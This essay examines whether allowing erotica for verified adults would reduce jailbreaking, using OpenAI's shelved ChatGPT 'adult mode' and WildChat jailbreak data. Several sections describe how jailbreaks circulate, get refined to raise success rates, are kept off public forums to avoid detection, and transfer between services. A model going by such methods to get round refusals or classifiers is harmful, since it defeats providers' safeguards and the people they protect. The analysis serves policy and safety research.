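# Does permitting adult content for verified adults reduce jailbreaking?

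## What OpenAI planned for verified adults, and why it stopped

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that ChatGPT would start offering "erotica for verified adults" around December. OpenAI had largely banned sexual material for three years (Fortune, 2025). It never released the planned setting, which became known as "adult mode". It postponed the launch twice, then put the project on hold indefinitely in March 2026.

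A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output that its provider forbids. Some jailbreakers want help with weapons or cyberattacks. According to one argument, many want sexual fiction or role-play that any adult could lawfully buy in a bookshop, so allowing it for adults would stop much of the jailbreaking and let providers concentrate on the dangerous remainder. Adult mode in ChatGPT would have been a very large test of that argument, but it never reached users, so nobody can compare jailbreaking before and after it. The episode still shows how much a cautious provider was willing to permit and what objections hindered the plan.

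### What an adult mode would change

Providers have several safeguards, or ways to stop forbidden output. The first is training. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company intended it as a guide for the people who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more like the ones they preferred. A model trained this way declines certain requests by itself, which is called a trained refusal. In one example from the first Model Spec, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model replies with a one-line apology.

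Providers usually back up the model's trained refusals with classifiers, separate models that label prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden. Human reviewers can also look at suspicious conversations. A jailbreak may get the model to write a story, but a classifier may still flag it, and the provider may ban the account of a user who keeps trying.

An adult mode would loosen these safeguards only for adult content, meaning sexual material about fictional adults that is lawful for adults to read or see. It would still ban always-prohibited content, which is sexual material that no adult setting would allow, such as anything involving minors or real people without their consent. OpenAI has continued to build safeguards against such material. In November 2026, it announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). A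 provider that permits adult content therefore still has to monitor sexual conversations and tell permitted stories from prohibited ones, in conversations that may be sexual from the first line.

OpenAI was building age prediction, which estimates from account details and behaviour whether a user is under 18, although Altman's post said "verified" and press reports often call the system "age verification". Age verification means checking a proof, such as an identity document or a live selfie. Both are forms of age assurance, the general name for any method of establishing a user's age. OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when the system could not tell with confidence whether someone was over 18, and that an adult caught by mistake could then prove their age.

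On that description, many "verified" adults would have been people a model guessed were adults. However, ChatGPT's app code, where the project was named "Citron mode", included a planned age verification step for users 18 and over, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI did not release the mode, so it remains unclear whether everyone would have had to show proof. This matters for jailbreaking because an adult who refuses to upload a document has the same reason to jailbreak as before.

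### From "age-appropriate contexts" to a launch date

OpenAI was considering adult content at least seventeen months before Altman's post. Its first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, contained a rule against "NSFW" (not safe for work) material. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule as covering content that "would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. In a comment just below the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly provide such content "in age-appropriate contexts".

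Joanne Jang, an OpenAI model lead who helped write the document, explained the comment in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, also published by Michigan Public as *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*. She wanted a conversation about whether erotic text and nude images should always be off limits. She said deepfakes, which are fabricated images or video of real people, were "out of the question, period". She did not think OpenAI was setting out to make pornography, but when pressed, she said this depended on how pornography was defined.

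Two outside researchers gave NPR differing views. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the harm might outweigh the benefit, and that images and video were more dangerous than text. Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, also saw serious risks, but preferred OpenAI offering lawful pornography with some care to people getting it from open-source models built without any. Like the jailbreaking argument, her view assumes that people who want this content will look for it somewhere. But she was worried about displacement, in which users blocked by one service move to another. Permission might well bring those users back without changing how many people try to break ChatGPT's rules.

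The next Model Spec came out on 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justified it in terms of "intellectual freedom" and did not mention erotica; its examples were political and cultural questions on one side and bomb-making on the other. The new guidelines themselves, as Nolan described them, permitted written erotica and other sensitive material in appropriate contexts, and OpenAI presented this as a step away from "AI paternalism". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported plans for a "grown-up mode" at the same time. By early 2025, then, OpenAI's rules had already moved some way from the flat prohibition of the year before. In October, Altman added a permission that depended on who was asking, whereas the February permission depended on the context of the request. OpenAI told Nolan that the October plan built on the latest Model Spec and kept its limits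 on harmful uses such as deepfakes.

Altman had sounded less keen in August 2025, when he said on a podcast with the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud OpenAI resisted features that would increase growth at the expense of its long-term goals. He gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example, and admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported those remarks alongside the October announcement in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*.

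Altman's post of 14 October, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), was mostly about relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions in general. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over users' mental health, which made it less useful and less enjoyable for the many users who had no such problems. He said the company now had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so it could relax most of the restrictions. Users would soon be able to ask for a chatbot that behaved like a friend or used a lot of emoji. Erotica came near the end, as an example of a principle he called "treat adult users like adults".

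Readers focused on the erotica anyway. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, objected, as did the businessman Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out well enough and expected parents to keep their children off ChatGPT altogether. The next day Altman wrote in a follow-up, quoted by The Daily Beast, that the post "blew up on the erotica point much more than I thought". He said that erotica had been one example of more freedom for adults, and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to set boundaries like those society already sets with R-rated films. He added that the company would still forbid things that harm other people, would treat users in a mental health crisis differently, and, for teenagers, would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

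Neither post mentions jailbreaking. Altman publicly justified the plan mainly by what adults are entitled to, and secondarily by users' enjoyment. OpenAI probably had a commercial reason too. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users", and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had suggested erotica would raise growth and revenue. None of these reasons concerns security, so the plan doesn't by itself support the security argument.

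### Five months of delay

OpenAI's staff and executives had no warning of the announcement, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Tangermann summarised in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* in mid-March 2026. The timing was also awkward, because only hours before Altman's post OpenAI had introduced a panel of outside researchers in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction to advise it on healthy uses of chatbots. OpenAI stated in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council could object to adult mode but not veto it.

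OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. It updated the Model Spec again on 18 December, but the change, announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles on safe and age-appropriate behaviour for users aged 13 to 17. An OpenAI executive gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new target for adult mode. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that in February the site had found signs of a "Naughty chats" feature in preparation, so work was evidently continuing.

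In early March, a spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was delaying the launch again, this time without a new date, to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence, personality and personalisation. The spokesperson said the company still believed in the principle, but that getting the experience right would "take more time".

The project was still active at this point, but mid-March reports described a smaller product than many people had imagined in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* said that users would be able to have explicit text conversations, but ChatGPT would not produce explicit images, audio or video. A spokeswoman called the result "smut rather than pornography", something closer to a romance novel. Tangermann linked the restriction to the danger of sexual images of real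 people, which had already caused serious trouble for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He also reported that OpenAI hoped to launch in about a month.

Restricting the plan to text makes sense as a way to limit harm, and it follows the distinction Li had drawn in 2024. It also reduces how much the plan could have done about jailbreaking. Users could have gotten a written love scene without jailbreaking, but those who wanted an explicit picture, even of an entirely fictional adult, would have had as much reason to jailbreak as before.

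On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and the company confirmed it. The decision came in the same week as the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, and OpenAI had discussed internally whether to scrap adult mode for good, according to The Decoder.

### The reported reasons

Most public information about the internal opposition comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times, many of them anonymously, and other outlets repeated it. The accounts broadly agree, but they give one side of the argument, and the people who wanted adult mode to go ahead barely appear in them.

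The first objections came from OpenAI's advisory council. When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, all the members opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*; Engadget put their number at eight. They feared that erotica from a chatbot would foster unhealthy emotional dependence, and they expected minors to find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it meant to proceed regardless. By March it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, including one from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*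 (2026).

Permitting adult content can greatly reduce jailbreaking only if many adults take up the permitted route and keep using it. But the advisory council worried about heavy, continuing use of a sexual chatbot because it feared users would become dependent. A provider could therefore accept the security argument in full and still decide that permission would do more harm than jailbreaking does.

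The Decoder reported that some staff had similar concerns about compulsive use, the crowding out of real relationships, and a tendency for conversations to move towards more and more extreme content. The last concern deserves more attention than it got, because if adults who start with permitted fiction drift towards material that is still forbidden, some of them will have a new reason to jailbreak. The press accounts contain no measurements of any such drift, so it remains only a concern.

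Other employees asked how erotica fitted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that one senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. TechRadar reported that the company attributed the dismissal to an allegation of discrimination and said it was unrelated to her objections, while she called the allegation "absolutely false". The timing invites suspicion but doesn't establish which account is right.

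Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw no reason to risk OpenAI's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The scandal over Grok's images made the risk easy to picture. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive, and noted that smaller, less prominent companies already serve the market for AI erotica. This is a guess about motives, but a plausible one, because the advisers had objected two months earlier without stopping the work. If it is right, a provider's incentives may have little to do with jailbreaking. Any gain in security would be hard to see from outside, while a scandal would be widely reported.

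OpenAI also faced two technical problems. Its age prediction had at one stage misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, a rate the company defended as normal for the industry. Engineers also found it hard to train models to write erotica reliably without producing illegal scenarios. These problems are much more relevant to whether permitting adult content can work than the disputes over mission and reputation, because the argument for it depends on a provider being able to recognise adults and to allow one kind of sexual story while refusing another.

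### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's public explanation was narrower. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision. It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". Engadget reported that the company also wanted to drop its "side quests" and focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that when the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add".

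This overlaps with the advisers' objection, since the council had warned about emotional attachment, but it does not involve investors. The company's explanation also shifted somewhat during March. Early in the month, the stated reason for delay was that other features had priority, which Android Authority took to mean that the team had not hit any obstacles. About a week later, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged internal concerns and technical challenges, while insisting that adult mode was still coming. By the end of the month, the stated reason was a lack of evidence. All of these reasons could be true, but they imply different conditions for trying again. If OpenAI is only busy, it can return to the project when it has time, but if it is waiting for long-term research on attachment, it may wait for years.

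No one is reported to have said, on or off the record, whether adult mode would reduce jailbreaking, and the question does not seem to have played a visible part in the decision to shelve it. The decision is therefore evidence that permitting adult content is costly and difficult to put into practice, but it is very weak evidence of how jailbreakers would have responded.

### Since March 2026

OpenAI still sorts its users by age, mainly to restrict the younger ones. In August 2026 it launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and began to enrol every user it detects as under 18. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Age prediction had been one of the conditions for adult mode, and OpenAI now runs it at scale but offers no adult mode.

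In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that ChatGPT discussed sex education, relationships and sexual health but still restricted requests for explicit material (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). The newspaper described adult mode as postponed, not cancelled, and found no launch date. OpenAI had still not set one by early December 2026, about a year after Altman had expected the feature to arrive.

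## The argument that permission reduces jailbreaking, premise by premise

The argument that permitting adult content would reduce jailbreaking has five premises:

1. Much jailbreaking seeks adult content.
2. The people who seek it would take a permitted route, meaning an official way to get it, if a provider offered one.
3. With fewer people seeking forbidden material, there would be fewer jailbreak attempts, and fewer people inventing jailbreaks and sharing them.
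4. The provider would put the effort it saved into preventing serious harms, such as child sexual abuse, weapons and cyberattacks.
5. The costs of permitting adult content would not cancel the gain.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that jailbreaking would fall. A provider could accept this and still keep its ban, either because it doubts that the effort saved would go toward preventing serious harms or because it thinks the drawbacks of permission would outweigh the benefits.

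Refusals push some people towards jailbreaking. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the chatbot service Character.AI, drew partly on what users wrote on Reddit. Far more of these users were frustrated by too little sexual behaviour from the chatbots than by too much, and some asked other users how to jailbreak the filters. The argument starts from this behaviour, but the study doesn't show what share of jailbreaking begins this way.

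### Who makes the argument

The closest thing to a public statement of the argument is *Optional NSFW Model for ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The poster asked for a setting that users could turn on after verifying their account or age. The sixth of the post's fourteen groups of reasons concerns people who use "convoluted phrasing or alternate tools" to get what ChatGPT refuses. The poster wrote that a permissive model "removes the need for 'workarounds'".

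The poster says ChatGPT wrote the list, so it is hard to treat as anyone's considered position. It also falls well short of the full argument, because it presents the end of workarounds as a convenience to users and doesn't include the claims that people would invent fewer jailbreaks or that OpenAI could turn its attention to serious harms. The closest it comes to a security benefit is a point under another heading, that an opt-in setting would help OpenAI monitor use and flag abuse.

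The people who replied mostly complained about refusals they found absurd. One said ChatGPT kept flagging research questions from their brother, a surgeon. Another thought OpenAI should prohibit explicit content involving minors and questions about making bombs, but that banning all NSFW material went too far. The jailbreaking argument relies on the same distinction between dangerous and merely adult requests, but this reply was about what the rules should forbid, not where a provider should spend its effort.

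A limited search found no laboratory, laboratory employee or researcher who states the argument. Providers may avoid it even if they find it persuasive, because using it would mean admitting that users routinely get past their refusals, and might seem to reward those users. Nobody with access to a provider's data appears to have had to defend the argument in public.

### Freedom and revenue

Two other arguments lead to the same policy, and people easily mistake them for this one.

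Altman's public reason for permitting erotica was adults' freedom, which he called an important part of OpenAI's mission, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024. *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'* (Brown, 2024) quotes the company's view that developers and users should have "the flexibility to use our services as they see fit", within its usage policies. Joanne Jang of OpenAI added that sexuality or nudity mattered in some users' creative work. Someone who holds this view would permit erotica whether or not doing so reduced jailbreaking.

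The revenue argument is that sexual content sells. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, thought OpenAI was earning little from subscriptions and that erotica would bring it "quick money" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). Qian's research put the number of active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding at about 29 million, not counting people who use general chatbots that way. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* called Altman's announcement a "blatant hail mary cash grab".

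Every new customer adds revenue, but one who comes from a companion app and has never tried to jailbreak ChatGPT does not reduce jailbreaking, and increases it slightly if they start trying.

Raising revenue and reducing jailbreaking can also favor different designs for an adult mode. One writer in the forum thread, who already paid $20 a month, offered $5 or $10 more for sexual content without interruptions. A provider interested in revenue would charge the extra fee. But the fee would deter some of the people who now get the same material by jailbreaking at no extra charge, and the security argument depends on those people switching to the adult mode.

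### How large the fall could be

Suppose users make J jailbreak attempts in a month while a provider bans adult content completely. If the provider then permits it for verified adults, the number of attempts falls by

**J × a × p × v × d − N**

where

- *a* is the share of attempts that seek adult content;
- *p* is the part of those attempts that seek something the new rules permit;
- *v* is the part of what remains that comes from adults who verify their age;
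- *d* is the part of what then remains that actually stops;
- *N* is the number of new attempts that permission provokes.

The fall in jailbreaking can be much smaller than the share of attempts that seek adult content, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let J be 1,000 attempts, half of which seek adult content. If the new rules permit 60 per cent of what these 500 attempts seek, 300 of them are for content that is now allowed. If half of those 300 come from adults who verify, and 80 per cent of that half stop, there are 120 fewer attempts. If permission also provokes 50 new attempts, the net fall is 70, or 7 per cent.

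| Case (all numbers invented) | a | p | v | d | N | Fall per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 70 (7%) |
| Favourable | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 518 (52%) |
| Favourable, but few adults verify | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 65 (6.5%) |

Because none of the four shares can exceed 1, their product can't exceed the smallest of them. If only a tenth of the relevant attempts come from adults who verify, the fall can't exceed 10 per cent, however popular erotica is and however generous the rules are. Several middling shares also produce a small fall, since four shares of 0.7 give only 24 per cent. New attempts offset a larger proportion of the gain when the gain is small. Fifty of them would cancel more than 40 per cent of it in the modest case, but less than a tenth in the favourable case.

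Each factor can be low for its own reasons. Jailbreaking for sexual content that is always prohibited doesn't count towards *a*, and there may be a good deal of it. Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art that had allowed mature content from the start, blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and O'Brien reports that engagement dropped. He gives no figures, but some of Civitai's users had probably come for material that no adult mode would permit.

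The factor *p* depends on the provider's rules, and OpenAI's text-only plan would have lowered it. Adults who would rather not prove their age lower *v*, as do minors, who can't verify as adults.

As for *d*, some verified adults would carry on jailbreaking because they enjoy it. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Among those who had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused, exploring its capabilities and boundaries was about as common a motive as entertainment or looking for specific information. People who like testing boundaries could still test the limits of an adult mode.

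This is also one source of *N*. Other sources are users who start with permitted fiction and then want something stronger, and newcomers drawn by the adult mode.

Estimating the shares in the formula from real data would be hard, because each share applies only to the attempts that remain after the previous step. For example, a survey showing that half of all adults would upload an identity document would not give *v*, because people who want erotica from a chatbot may be more protective of their privacy than adults in general.

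The formula is also based on attempts, while surveys usually count people. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 114 respondents had tried once to get round a refusal and 117 had tried several times. One person in the second group might make more attempts in a week than dozens of people in the first have ever made. If the people who make the most attempts are the ones who refuse to verify, a share based on people will greatly overestimate how much permission reduces jailbreaking.

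The number of jailbreaks can also fall just because of how jailbreaking is defined. Once the rules permit erotica, someone who pastes in the same prompt as before to get it no longer counts as jailbreaking, although their behaviour hasn't changed. A provider should probably still count that person, since a prompt that switches off many refusals at once may still produce dangerous output. Only people who drop the prompt and ask directly should count towards *d*.

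The formula leaves out every harm that doesn't involve a jailbreak attempt. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, describes a customer's text role-play game in which stories quickly turned sexual. Some involved children, and sometimes the model rather than the user introduced that theme. In those cases, the model produced prohibited content without a jailbreak. An adult mode could therefore reduce jailbreaking and still increase the amount of always-prohibited content a model produces.

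### Fewer attempts and fewer working jailbreaks

Premise 3 contains two claims: that people would make fewer jailbreak attempts, and that fewer people would invent and share jailbreaks. The formula measures only the attempts. For serious harms, the invention of jailbreaks matters more than the number of attempts, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one jailbreak that works.

People can jailbreak a chatbot without writing their own jailbreak. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, collected universal jailbreaks, which anyone could combine with their own request. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), logged-in users upvoted prompts that worked and downvoted those that failed, and the site listed the most popular near the top.

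Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people each make five jailbreak attempts a month, and that ten of them write jailbreaks while the other 190 copy them. If 100 of the copiers move to an adult mode, attempts fall by half, but the ten who write jailbreaks publish as many as before.

In practice, jailbreak authors are less separate from their readers than that. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once, and the researchers concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing.

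But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. That comes to about 250 prompts, so 3.5 per cent of the accounts may have supplied as much as 18 per cent of the collection. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

This is more favorable to premise 3 than the picture of ten authors and 190 copiers. If hundreds of casual users contribute a prompt each, and many of them want erotica, then permitting it would remove some of the people who write jailbreaks as well as the audience. Users also give authors free testing. Shen and colleagues found that the comments under shared jailbreaks were often about whether they worked.

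But most of what the crowd produced didn't last. The researchers grouped the prompts into 131 families by similar wording. About 91 per cent had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on questions from 13 forbidden categories, including pornography and malware. On average, a prompt got an answer from GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, 69 per cent of the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Losing several hundred weak prompts would hardly matter to a malicious user who still had those five.

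What such a user cares about is how many good jailbreaks are in circulation, which depends on how many new ones appear and how long each survives. If ten appear each month and last two months, about 20 are in circulation at any time. Suppose that permission reduces the new ones to eight a month. If each now lasts two and a half months, there are still 20. (These numbers are invented too.)

Jailbreaks could well last longer with fewer users, because a provider can spot a prompt more easily when thousands of people paste it in. Shen and colleagues found some jailbreak authors on Discord asking others not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. However, larger families lasted longer, perhaps because people keep making new versions of whatever works. The study can't separate the two effects, so it is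 unclear whether fewer users would leave fewer good jailbreaks in circulation.

A provider would also lose some early warning of weaknesses in its safeguards. People who jailbreak for erotica keep testing those safeguards, and when they succeed the result is usually a story that does little harm. If they stop, the provider may first learn of a weakness from somebody with worse intentions. It could pay testers to do the same work, but that would offset some of the effort permission was supposed to save.

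After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 per cent of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The researchers raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48 to 86 per cent by making small changes to them. A few dedicated people could have made the same changes, whatever everyone else was using ChatGPT for.

All of these figures come from 2023 and are out of date, since providers have replaced the models and added safeguards. But a jailbreak written for one service can still work on another. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Mindgard found that a jailbreak which had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. If OpenAI alone permitted erotica, people would still have reason to write jailbreaks for stricter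 services, and some of those would probably also work on ChatGPT.

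## How much jailbreaking seeks lawful adult content

Providers could test premise 1 on their own traffic, but they keep that traffic private, so outside researchers have to use conversations that people agreed to publish. The best-known collection suggests that erotica was the most common purpose of the most popular jailbreaks in 2023 and early 2024, although the people whose conversations it contains were far from typical users.

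### The jailbreaks in WildChat

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers gave the public free access to the models behind ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish what they wrote.

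Many of the jailbreaks people used there were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues picked out the seven most prominent and counted the uses and users of each. Three of the seven have names that advertise erotica. Together, those three account for 6,470 of 9,845 uses, or 66 per cent, but only 593 of 1,297 users, or 46 per cent. (Anyone who tried two of the prompts counts twice in the user totals.)

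The two percentages differ because people who wanted erotica came back more often. The most popular erotic prompt averaged more than 18 uses per user. Do Anything Now, a general-purpose jailbreak, had the most users but averaged about four.

The formula's *a* is a share of attempts, so 66 per cent is the closer match. That figure may be too low, since some people who pasted in a general-purpose jailbreak presumably wanted erotica too. Such a jailbreak works with any request, so its name may not indicate what the user wanted.

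The figure could also be too high. Some users of the erotic prompts may have wanted content that is always prohibited, which doesn't count towards *a*. The tally of seven famous prompts also leaves out everyone who wrote their own, and those people may have had different aims.

The most popular erotic jailbreak, which Zhao and colleagues print in full, instructs the model to drop all of its restrictions, not just the sexual ones.

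### Conversations, flagged messages and jailbreak attempts

Other figures for sexual use of WildChat range from 7 to almost 90 per cent, mainly because researchers divided by different things.

VICE reported that a Washington Post analysis found 7 per cent of conversations sought sexual content. The analysis focused on users' first prompts, according to the extract in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, so it would have missed conversations that turned sexual later. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of AI training data, put sexual role-play at 12 per cent of recorded interactions.

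In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label explicit prompts in a later release of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. They counted fetish content and body humour as explicit, as well as sex. The model labelled 8.5 per cent of WildChat as explicit, but 43.5 per cent of the prompts that asked for a story.

Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over their data. It flagged about 6 per cent of user messages, and 88.5 per cent of those were sexual.

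| What the researchers counted in WildChat | Sexual share |
|---|---|
| Conversations, mainly by first prompt (Washington Post) | 7% |
| All prompts (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 8.5% |
| All interactions, role-play only (*Consent in Crisis*) | 12% |
| Prompts asking for a story (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 43.5% |
| Users of seven popular jailbreaks (Zhao and colleagues) | 46% |
| Uses of the same seven jailbreaks (Zhao and colleagues) | 66% |
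| User messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier (Zhao and colleagues) | 88.5% |

Only the two rows about the seven jailbreaks are directly relevant to premise 1. The share of conversations that involve sexual material measures how popular it is, but not whether people had to jailbreak to get it.

The share of flagged messages depends on which categories the classifier covers. Zhao and colleagues report results for five: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A politely worded request for malware fits none of these, so the 88.5 per cent figure can't show that sexual requests outnumber dangerous ones. The classifier also misses some sexual material. Deshmukh and colleagues found many erotic prompts in the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic.

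Most people who wanted sexual material in WildChat probably didn't use a famous jailbreak to get it. The classifier's figures imply roughly 140,000 sexual messages from users, compared with 6,470 uses of the three erotic jailbreaks. The difference is very large, even allowing for jailbreaks that opened long conversations and users who wrote their own. In April and May 2023, the models' replies were even more likely to be toxic than the users' messages. That changed after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update. Most copied jailbreaks may therefore have been used to seek erotica, even if most people who wanted erotica simply asked for it.

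### Newer counts

A limited search found no newer count that sorts jailbreak attempts by purpose. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat. It classed about 5 per cent of them as jailbreak attempts and a third of those attempts as successful.

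Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever a toxicity detector scored the user's side of it above a threshold. This method could count someone who bluntly asks for a sex scene and miss someone who uses an inoffensively worded trick to get a weapon recipe. They also found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, which is less surprising if many of the attempts were just crude messages.

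*JailbreaksOverTime*, by contrast, used WildChat as its source of harmless queries, although Zhao and colleagues had found thousands of jailbreaks in it. Any estimate of how much jailbreaking is sexual depends on choices like these.

Deshmukh and colleagues labelled which story prompts were explicit and which contained a jailbreak, and published the data, so another researcher could count how often the two occur together. That count would cover only stories and would leave out people who jailbreak for malware or drug recipes.

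### Why WildChat's users are not typical

Zhao and colleagues warn that Hugging Face attracts people who work in IT, that users had shared the link on several Reddit forums, and that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid on a site that required registration. Anonymity matters most here because visitors had no account to lose and no chat history for a partner to find, so WildChat probably attracted a larger share of people seeking erotica than ChatGPT did.

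A small number of heavy users also have a large effect on the figures. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations involved fiction, and that "power users" dominated it. Some asked for variations on the same story for months. In the larger release, Deshmukh and colleagues traced 275,635 story prompts to 14,404 internet addresses, with a mean of 19 prompts per address and a median of two.

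The Washington Post, as quoted by beSpacific, reported that researchers considered the conversations largely representative of chatbot use, but Anthropic's comparison with its own traffic gives reason for doubt. *Clio* (2024), which describes the company's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, found that use of Claude.ai differed significantly from both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. LMSYS had more prompts that tested the limits of AI systems, and a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Claude's users are not typical of everyone either, but the comparison shows how much the mix of requests can vary between services.

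It would therefore be a mistake to use 66 per cent in the formula for ChatGPT. Based on WildChat, erotica is likely to be a major reason for jailbreaking, but a provider can't infer from that data whether it accounts for a fifth or two thirds of jailbreaking on its own service.

### What people mean by sexual content

OpenAI's text-only adult mode would have best suited written stories, where a user describes characters and a plot and the model writes the scene. Demand for such stories is what Gupta et al. and Deshmukh et al. documented most fully.

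In interactive role-play, the user plays one character and the chatbot another. OpenAI planned to allow explicit text conversations, which would probably have included this kind of role-play. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts about compulsive chatbot use and found 23 about sexual content. One person wrote explicit stories with GPT-4, and another used Character.AI as a source of pornography. Users valued getting exactly what they wanted, including niche material. A permitted route could fail to serve some of them, because the more specific a request is, the more likely it is to break a remaining rule.

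Role-play is popular where filters are loose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, found that role-play made up more than half of open-model use. Much role-play isn't sexual, however, so this figure doesn't measure demand for erotica.

Other people want a lasting romantic companion. Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions about alignment at Anthropic, objected after Altman's announcement that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. 404 Media reported that she was more worried about the relationships, mostly because they could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". A provider that agreed with her might permit explicit short stories but stop its chatbot from acting as someone's girlfriend, so people who wanted that would still have a reason to jailbreak.

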